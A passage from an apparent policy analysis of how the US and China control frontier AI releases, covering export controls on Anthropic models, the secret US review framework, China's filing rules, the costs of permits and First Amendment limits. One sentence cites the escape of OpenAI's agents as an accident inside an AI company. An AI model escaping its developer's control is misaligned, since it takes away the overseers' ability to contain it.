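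Neither measure had become law by early December. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus on AI rules. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Some details of the July bill may therefore change. Also on November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline for another bipartisan safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

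The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will have to be reintroduced. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) thinks the Democrats' midterm victory could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but will not end the patchwork of state rules.

### Holding developers to account under older laws

Officials and private groups have acted without waiting for Congress. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

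The FTC already has the power to compel evidence that the FRONTIER Act would deny the Under Secretary. Its authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices, so it is well suited to cases where a company advertises a safeguard it doesn't use. It is much less suited to cases where a company admits to running a dangerous model, because the agency would have to show that the practice was unfair to consumers.

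Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following a suit by Florida in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. The states allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases assisted with suicide or violence or failed to discourage it. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. Lawsuits work best in cases like these, where people say a product has already hurt them. The suits could make chatbots safer without establishing whether the next training run is dangerous.

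In a suit filed in San Francisco on November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

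The FRONTIER Act would probably not prevent such a suit, because it leaves general state laws in place. But the nonprofits are asking a judge to impose the strictest kind of oversight, a prohibition, under a law that doesn't mention AI. The judge would have to decide which models were too advanced to allow and what evidence would justify lifting the ban, without help from an agency's technical staff.

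## How the United States and China already control model releases

In June 2026, the US executive branch also used an older export control law to force Anthropic to take two models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a model at officials' request. China controls releases too, but under published rules that require a company to register a chatbot before the public can use it.

### From Mythos to the export controls

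The American controls developed in steps, few of which rested on a specific legal power:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits its Mythos Preview model to chosen organizations | None; the company decided |
| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 invites developers to share models early | The president's authority over federal agencies |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a license for foreigners to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law |
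| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a few partners | None; officials made a request |
| July | Officials start approving lists of early users | None clearly; the June order mentions only collaboration |
| August | Officials finish a framework for reviewing models and keep it secret | Executive Order 14409 |
| September | Six companies sign safety commitments | None; the commitments are voluntary |

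Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to organizations that would use it to secure their own systems, in a program called Project Glasswing.

Executive Order 14409 gave the government a part in such decisions. According to the Hoover Institution, it was a scaled-back version of a draft that President Trump had withdrawn. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered. Besides giving officials the 30 days of early access, it can work with them to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The order would not cover a model whose only danger was that it could help make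 a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service also warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the risks.

The order's disclaimer of licensing is narrow. It provides that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement, but officials keep whatever powers other laws give them. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer that received a demand for a license could not sue based on the disclaimer.

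Such a demand came ten days later, on June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

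The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department tell a particular company that it needs a license, if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

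The department sends these "is-informed" letters privately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It had never applied one so broadly. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, it is odd that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries to restrict foreigners from every country.

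There is also some doubt about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown points out that the department concluded, in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or code. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't already have that power.

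Outsiders cannot easily judge the evidence behind the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials had described only one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same, and that recalling models over such weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that, according to a person close to the company, the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If so, either officials learned something important within three days, or their approval meant less than Anthropic thought.

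Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the letter at a House hearing in July, as S&P Global (2026) reported. A member had asked about a news report that Amazon's chief executive complained to the White House about the models' guardrails. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. He also said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary export license applications.

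The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26, Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

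Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, had sued to overturn the letter. It dropped the case once service returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, so the suit ended without a ruling on whether the department had the power it used.

### Requests, partner lists and a secret framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day as Lutnick's partial exemption for Mythos 5. It had planned a public release, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Both statements appear in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The wait was only 12 days, and OpenAI described the government's intervention as a request rather than an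 order.

Later that month, CNBC reported that the administration was also deciding which organizations could use new models early, through a program called Gold Eagle. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the government now had to approve Anthropic's list of Glasswing partners and OpenAI's list for a similar program, Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. The June order provides for officials and developers to choose partners together, which gives the government much less power than a veto would.

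A bank with early access to a model like Mythos can repair its software before criminals have anything comparable, while other banks have to wait.

Officials finished the framework for reviewing models by their August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read it but few open-source developers had. A coalition of groups from the left and right called on the White House to publish it. Their complaint is partly about competition, since a company that knows how officials will test its next model can prepare for the tests during training.

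The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether participating developers could still share their models with foreign governments.

Officials have good reason to keep their hacking tests secret. If they published them, developers could train models specifically to do well on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worry the government. That does not justify hiding the deadlines, the procedure or the name of the official who decides.

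The administration has since asked AI companies for promises about their internal safety practices. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which includes independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On December 3, the White House published deadlines. Each company is to form a team to monitor model safety and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31.

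These commitments improve on those the Biden White House obtained in 2023 and never monitored. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The commitments also don't settle how officials will decide whether to ask for the next delay.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The administration's position is that companies take part voluntarily. On the text of the order, a developer needs nobody's approval to release a model.

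Adam Conner, who wrote both the October article and the one for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing. In his view, officials now set the standards a model must meet, choose its first users and decide when everyone else can have it. They publish no criteria, have no deadline for answering developers and offer no procedure for appeals.

Kessler supplied the best evidence for this view at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. Companies that cooperate because they fear an export control letter are not really doing so voluntarily.

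Conner goes too far, though, in describing the export controls as punishment for refusing the government's requests, because Anthropic had reportedly submitted Fable 5 for testing and received approval. Cooperating therefore didn't protect the company, which is perhaps a worse problem for developers than being punished for refusing. A permit that officials could revoke only for stated reasons would have given Anthropic more security.

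Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and operates after the fact. The timing made the June decision more disruptive because, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people already had access to the model when officials intervened. A permit office would have had to raise its concerns before anyone depended on the model.

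The argument for the administration's approach is that officials can't spend a year writing regulations before acting on a new model that can break into hospitals and power companies. Even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Kessler told the hearing that more regulation does not equal more national security. But a statute can also provide for emergencies, as the FRONTIER Act would with temporary suspension orders. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress define each agency's role and put CAISI, rather than intelligence and cyber-defense agencies, in charge of evaluating models.

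### Whether officials can use such power to punish a company

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is useful evidence because courts have examined the government's case. In July 2025, the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It later asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", DW reported.

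On February 27 and March 3, 2026, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems. They also told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence for these actions as "slim."

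The government had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict. In August, the California court ruled against one designation. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a danger. Almost any developer can influence the models it supplies, so this reasoning leaves officials a lot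 of freedom to choose which developers to designate.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

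Both rulings could be legally correct because they concern different laws. The California ruling matters more for designing a permit system. The court found that officials had used a national security power to punish a company for what it said, and the power to refuse permits would give officials another way to do that.

The export controls were not necessarily a second punishment. Officials also delayed OpenAI's model, though OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, and they restored Anthropic's models fairly quickly. But Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that personality differences had worsened the dispute over export controls, and that the relationship recovered after repeated conversations between an Anthropic executive and senior officials. By September, Lutnick was describing Anthropic as "back on the right side". A company's standing with a cabinet secretary should not affect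 whether it may release a model, but nobody can show that it doesn't while the criteria are secret.

Conner gives two hypothetical examples of how a president could abuse this power. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. Or the president could block one company's model while allowing that of a rival, perhaps one his family had invested in. Under the present arrangement, either could happen without the public finding out.

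### How China registers AI services

*AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes both China and the United States as tightening control over frontier models. But China's main controls date from August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The measures require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most public chatbots.

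The company first tests its own model and sends a report on the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It also submits its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the national office in Beijing, which makes the final decision. Approved services appear on a public list. Under Chinese law, this is a filing rather than a license, but a company that has to complete it before opening a chatbot to the public needs the regulator's approval in practice.

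Chinese technical requirements published in February 2024, which later became a national standard, set pass marks for models. They list 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. For the main test, the company asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of another set that it ought to answer, so a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject would fail.

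China's rules are much more precise than anything American officials have published about their reviews, but they mostly concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial rights. A model that could hack into a power grid might pass if it answered the test questions acceptably.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed China's national filing. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025, an increase of about one service every two days, and has continued to grow. Provinces keep a simpler register of products that companies build on models already filed.

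The process is less predictable than one would expect from the pass marks. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were putting questions directly to the models. A company in Hangzhou failed its first review without a clear explanation and took months to pass.

China has tightened the rules around its filing system. Amendments to its Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026 added a provision on AI, which includes closer monitoring of AI risks, and raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). In late December 2025, the regulator also proposed extra security assessments for chatbots that imitate human companions.

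### How the two systems compare with a lawful permit

A permit regime that met ordinary legal standards would differ from both systems:

| | Lawful permit regime | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Published | Secret framework | Published, but partly vague |
| Reasons for a refusal | Written and specific | No details in the June 12 letter | Sometimes unclear |
| Time limit | Fixed by law | None published | Reviews can take months |
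| Equal treatment | One test for all developers | Private letters and requests to single companies | Common tests, with wide discretion for officials |
| Court review | Prompt and independent | Possible, but narrow for export controls | No independent courts |

China does better at publishing its rules. A Chinese startup can read the standard and prepare for the tests, while an American startup can't read the framework that may decide when it can release its model. American officials have also dealt with companies one at a time. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply equally to everyone.

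Courts constrain the government more in the United States than in China. Anthropic sued the government over the supply-chain label and won one of its two cases, which is hard to imagine in China, where the Communist Party controls the judiciary. However, the American export control statute exempts most decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. A challenger generally has to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, and can't win just by showing that the decision was unreasonable.

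Published rules don't prevent a government from abusing its control over AI. Conner worries that American officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content before allowing its release, though free-speech law might well forbid such demands. China makes them openly, and its companies have no independent court that could overturn them. A permit law therefore needs to limit what officials may consider, as well as require them to publish their criteria.

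Neither country requires permission to train a model. China's 2023 measures exempt research and internal use that don't provide a service to the Chinese public. Lutnick's letter applied even within Anthropic, since it covered the company's foreign employees, but it concerned two finished models and would not have stopped the company from training another.

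## The costs of permits and the legal limits on them

A training permit would go further than either government has gone. Even honest and competent officials could do harm by keeping new companies out of the industry or delaying useful models. Opponents also argue that permits would help China, that nobody could enforce them against models anyone can download, and that American courts would strike down a permit requirement.

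### Keeping competitors out

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want and use it against their competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which chose the airlines that could fly between American states. The board had not let any new company join the major airlines since its creation in 1938.

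In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) saw the campaign for AI licensing as regulatory capture in progress. They expected licensing to leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, and to help those companies dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. They also thought this concentration would be dangerous. If thousands of apps run on one model, a security flaw in it affects them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, someone it rejects may be turned down everywhere. Smith, who favors licensing, concedes that sprawling or overbroad rules could entrench a few powerful companies.

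Companies can capture a permit office without bribery, because the office needs standards and the leading companies have already written some. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest modeling the government's tests on industry standards such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks, because this would help persuade a court that the tests were aimed narrowly at real dangers. This is sensible legal advice, but two companies would then have shaped the tests that their competitors had to pass.

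In 1978, Congress voted to end the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over who could enter the airline industry but kept the FAA's safety certificates, and new airlines soon appeared. The rule that had kept them out required them to show that the public needed another airline, which existing airlines could dispute. A permit law for AI could avoid this problem by forbidding officials to consider the effect on competitors. Nuclear power is a worse precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new power reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, although weak demand and high building costs were a large part of the reason.

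Supporters of permits reply that thresholds would reach only about five companies. The Center for American Progress counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also developing frontier models. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. An ordinary startup would therefore have had few duties under it.

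This protects small companies that mean to stay small, but it does less for a company trying to become the sixth frontier developer, the competitor the leaders have most reason to fear. Suppose that company plans the $150 million run from the earlier example, and its application costs $10 million. That is a nuisance, but waiting for approval could cost far more. If the company has already rented 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, leaving them idle during a 60-day review would cost it $288 million. Google could use its chips to serve customers in the meantime. The law could avoid most of this cost by letting companies apply before they rent the chips and by holding officials to a deadline.

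Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that licensing, which Altman proposed in 2023, is not enough on its own, especially if it covers only efforts above a certain scale. Extending permits to smaller models would meet the objection about scale but make the entry problem much worse.

The companies' behavior since 2023 doesn't fit the capture theory very well. If permits favored the leading companies, those companies should be asking for them. But Altman has dropped the idea, and OpenAI's blueprint would give nobody the power to block a release. NetChoice, an industry group, objected even to the audits in the June draft, saying they could put trade secrets at risk. Only Amodei wants the government to be able to refuse a model. Capture is more likely to affect the details of a permit law, such as which tests count, than whether one exists.

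### What a delay costs

Suppose a new model is worth $0.2 billion a day to society, or $73 billion a year, beyond what people already get from older models. A 60-day review then costs $12 billion. To be worthwhile, it has to prevent at least that much expected harm:

reduction needed in the chance of harm = daily value × days of delay ÷ size of the harm

For a $1 trillion catastrophe, that is $12 billion ÷ $1,000 billion, or 1.2 percentage points. Changing one number at a time gives:

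| What changes | Cost of the delay | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12 billion | 1.2 points |
| The review takes 10 days | $2 billion | 0.2 points |
| The review takes 180 days | $36 billion | 3.6 points |
| The model is worth $0.05 billion a day | $3 billion | 0.3 points |
| The model is worth $1 billion a day | $60 billion | 6 points |
| The harm is $100 billion | $12 billion | 12 points |
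| The harm is $10 trillion | $12 billion | 0.12 points |

The model in the liability example had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A 60-day review of that model could not pay for itself, because even removing the danger completely would lower the risk by only one percentage point. The precaution in that example left society $7 billion better off, so a review that made the developer take it would justify a delay of at most 35 days.

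Long reviews are therefore justified only if the catastrophe is more likely or larger. A trillion dollars is small for the disasters that most worry supporters of permits. American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they write safety rules, so 100,000 deaths come to over $1 trillion. For a pandemic that killed ten million people, the same review would need to lower the risk by only about one in 8,000 to justify its cost. But nobody can measure a change that small, and almost any delay looks justified if the assumed disaster is large enough.

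Critics are more likely to overstate the daily value. People keep using the old models while they wait, so the daily value should include only the new model's improvement over the old ones. A review also costs nothing on days when the developer is still running its own tests. If those tests take 40 of the 60 days, the review adds 20 days and costs $4 billion.

Waiting can also be dangerous. EFF, a digital rights group, cites an open letter from security experts who said the June export controls kept defenders from using the best models to fix flaws before attackers found them. If a delay raised the chance of a $1 trillion cyberattack by 0.3 percentage points, the review in the first row would have to lower the risk by 1.5 points instead of 1.2.

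At $0.2 billion a day, the 18 days of controls on Anthropic's models cost $3.6 billion, and OpenAI's 12-day wait cost $2.4 billion. The Anthropic figure is probably too low, because the controls took away models that customers had already started using. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. A company can't plan around a letter that arrives late on a Friday afternoon the way it can around a 60-day review it knows about.

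### Blocking safe models and passing dangerous ones

Drug regulators have long faced this trade-off. They can err by approving a harmful drug or by keeping a good one from patients, and guarding against one mistake usually makes the other more common. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a bad approval can sue and testify to Congress, while patients whom a delayed drug would have saved seldom find out.

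In 1962, Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained from the law. The law probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since drug research became less productive in Britain too.

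Rushing officials can lead them to approve unsafe products. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs just before its deadlines, and that those drugs later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. An agency with a deadline for AI permits would need enough staff to meet it without rushing.

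How strict a permit office should be also depends on what people lose by waiting. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving such a drug against the harm of rejecting one that works. They calculated that the figure should be around 25 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but below 2.5 percent for some less deadly diseases. By the same logic, a permit office should be stricter with a model that gives attackers new capabilities than with one that only defends computer networks better.

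The break-even calculation can include both mistakes, approving dangerous models and blocking safe ones. Suppose 2 percent of models would cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a 60-day review catches 80 percent of those. On average, the review prevents $16 billion of harm per model and costs $12 billion in delay. Suppose it also blocks 5 percent of safe models, and each blocked model costs society another $40 billion before a replacement arrives. Those blocks cost about $2 billion per model reviewed, leaving a net gain of about $2 billion. If the office blocks 15 percent of safe models, the review does more harm than good.

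Researchers can study the FDA's mistakes because it has made thousands of decisions and patients' results are on record. Nobody has similar data on AI reviews, so the 80 percent and the 5 percent are guesses. Daniel Carpenter, who led the 2012 study, doubts that the drug model transfers easily to AI. *An FDA for AI?*, which he wrote with Ezell, concludes that approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly if governments applied it simplistically.

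### Models that anyone can download

Kapoor and Narayanan's other main objection was that nobody could enforce a licensing law. Criminals would ignore it, and the state could catch them only by watching data centers, more of which it would have to watch as training got cheaper. The computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open-weight language models (those whose weights anyone can download), had cost less than $1 million to train, on 384 chips over 60 days.

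Falcon had 40 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, which comes to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about one four-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold, so it would not have needed a frontier permit. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that licensing only the most powerful models might be more practical, but thought it would gain a few years at most.

Since then, secret frontier training has become harder. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 70 times as many as Falcon. It is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Few criminals could train a model that large, and a government could find the training cluster on its own territory.

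Permits would also provide only limited time to prepare for dangerous models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, on an index from the research group Epoch AI. If American officials refuse to let a company release a dangerous model, the public may be able to download a similar one four months later. That is long enough to repair a lot of software, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing, but not to prepare for an engineered pandemic. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading vulnerable computer systems.

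A permit law can be impossible to enforce and still concentrate the industry if it binds American companies and no one else. Meta would need permission to post a model's weights, while Moonshot could post its own from Beijing. American researchers who need weights to study, and businesses that want a cheap model they can run themselves, would download the Chinese model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one popular comparison of text models and cost 40 percent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

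Officials would still have good reason to be stricter with open weights, because they can't suspend a model that strangers have copied. They should consider whether the release would add dangerous abilities to those people can already download. A model no more dangerous than Kimi K3 should get its permit almost automatically, since refusing it would protect nobody. The first open model with a new dangerous ability should face the strictest review.

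### Whether permits would help China

American officials used to assume they had time before Chinese AI caught up. The government's testing body, CAISI, found in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. After Kimi K3 came out, Axios reported that the American lead might have collapsed much faster than expected.

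Kimi K3 has probably not caught up with Claude Fable 5. According to scaling01, it beat Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 benchmarks whose results Moonshot published itself, though it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Opus 4.8 on 30. Still, a lead of a few months is short enough for delays in issuing permits to matter.

A release permit would use up less of the lead than a training permit, because the developer can continue its research while officials examine the finished model. If each training review delays a run by 30 days and the developer trains two generations of models a year, it loses 60 days a year. After three and a half years, it has lost seven months, the whole average lead.

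This assumes that Chinese companies would keep their pace if American ones slowed down. They might not, because they learn partly from American models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes Anthropic's frequent warnings that DeepSeek and others copy its models' abilities through distillation. Security conditions could also protect the American lead. A 30-day delay to fix a company's defenses is worthwhile if it stops a Chinese intelligence service from stealing the model.

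Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI with export controls, but that it can regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, as China and European states do. China's example only partly supports their argument, because its rules don't cover training. Europe's example offers little support because, by Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

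The objection gets stronger as the gap between American and Chinese models narrows. An American delay then gives up a larger share of the lead and prevents less harm, because people can get a similar model from China. A permit could still prevent accidents inside American companies, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, whatever China does. But a long American review to prevent misuse by the public makes sense mainly if China agrees to something similar.

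### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and the Supreme Court has said that the amendment's chief purpose is to prevent censorship before publication. If training or releasing a model is speech, requiring a permit for it begins to resemble that kind of censorship.

Courts have mostly addressed the question in cases about older software. In the 1990s, the government required a license to export encryption programs, and Daniel Bernstein, a professor, sued for the right to publish one. In 1999, a federal appeals court agreed that source code, the version of a program that people can read, was speech when cryptographers used it to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew that opinion, so it isn't binding. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, held more broadly that the First Amendment protects source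 code.

In February 2026, a third appeals court took a narrower view in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about files for 3D-printing guns. Judge Cheryl Krause of the Third Circuit wrote that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, she noted that kicking someone in the shins communicates the idea of kicking very well, but nobody has a right to do it. She wrote that judges should look at what kind of code it is, who uses it and how, what it is for, and what it communicates. The company lost because it had not shown that its files expressed anything.

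Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that a file's function should affect how much regulation the government can justify, not whether the file counts as speech. New Jersey's response was due on September 11, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026).

Under the Third Circuit's test, a model's weights are probably not speech, because they determine what a computer does and nobody reads them to learn what the developer thinks. Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion, but believe that the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. They rely partly on the Bernstein case, which they read as denying protection to code meant only for machines. The Third Circuit, however, says the Bernstein court expressed no opinion on such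 code. The Second Circuit has treated machine-readable code as speech when one programmer sends it to another. A researcher who posts weights for other researchers may therefore have a stronger claim to protection than a company that sells access.

Training a model is further from speech than releasing one. A training permit limits what a company may do with 100,000 chips but leaves it free to publish its algorithms and criticize the officials. A developer could object that limiting the printing press limits the newspaper. That argument has some legal support, since the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink in 1983. But unlike a printing press, a training run can produce a model that can break into hospitals' computer systems.

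The text a model writes for people is the hardest thing for a permit to regulate legally. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it as the user's speech, and readers have their own right to receive it. A permit that depended on how a model answered questions would therefore be easier to challenge in court than one that depended on physical security.

### When the government may require permission first

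Lawyers call a government order that stops speech before it happens a prior restraint. Courts almost never let the government ban the publication of particular information. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War because it could not show that publication would surely do "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, a judge did block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A law that classified AI research as secret would have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard, and Mark and Scher think speculative dangers might not be enough.

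Permit systems face an easier legal test. A permit system that restricts speech can still be lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. Approval regulation conflicts with the last condition because it puts the burden on the developer. If courts treated releasing a model as speech, Congress might have to shift that burden to the government.

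The government can skip these safeguards if its rule does not depend on what anyone says, as when a city requires a permit for a large event in a park. It then only has to show that the rule serves an important public interest reasonably well. A rule aimed at particular subjects is much harder to defend, because the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling reason.

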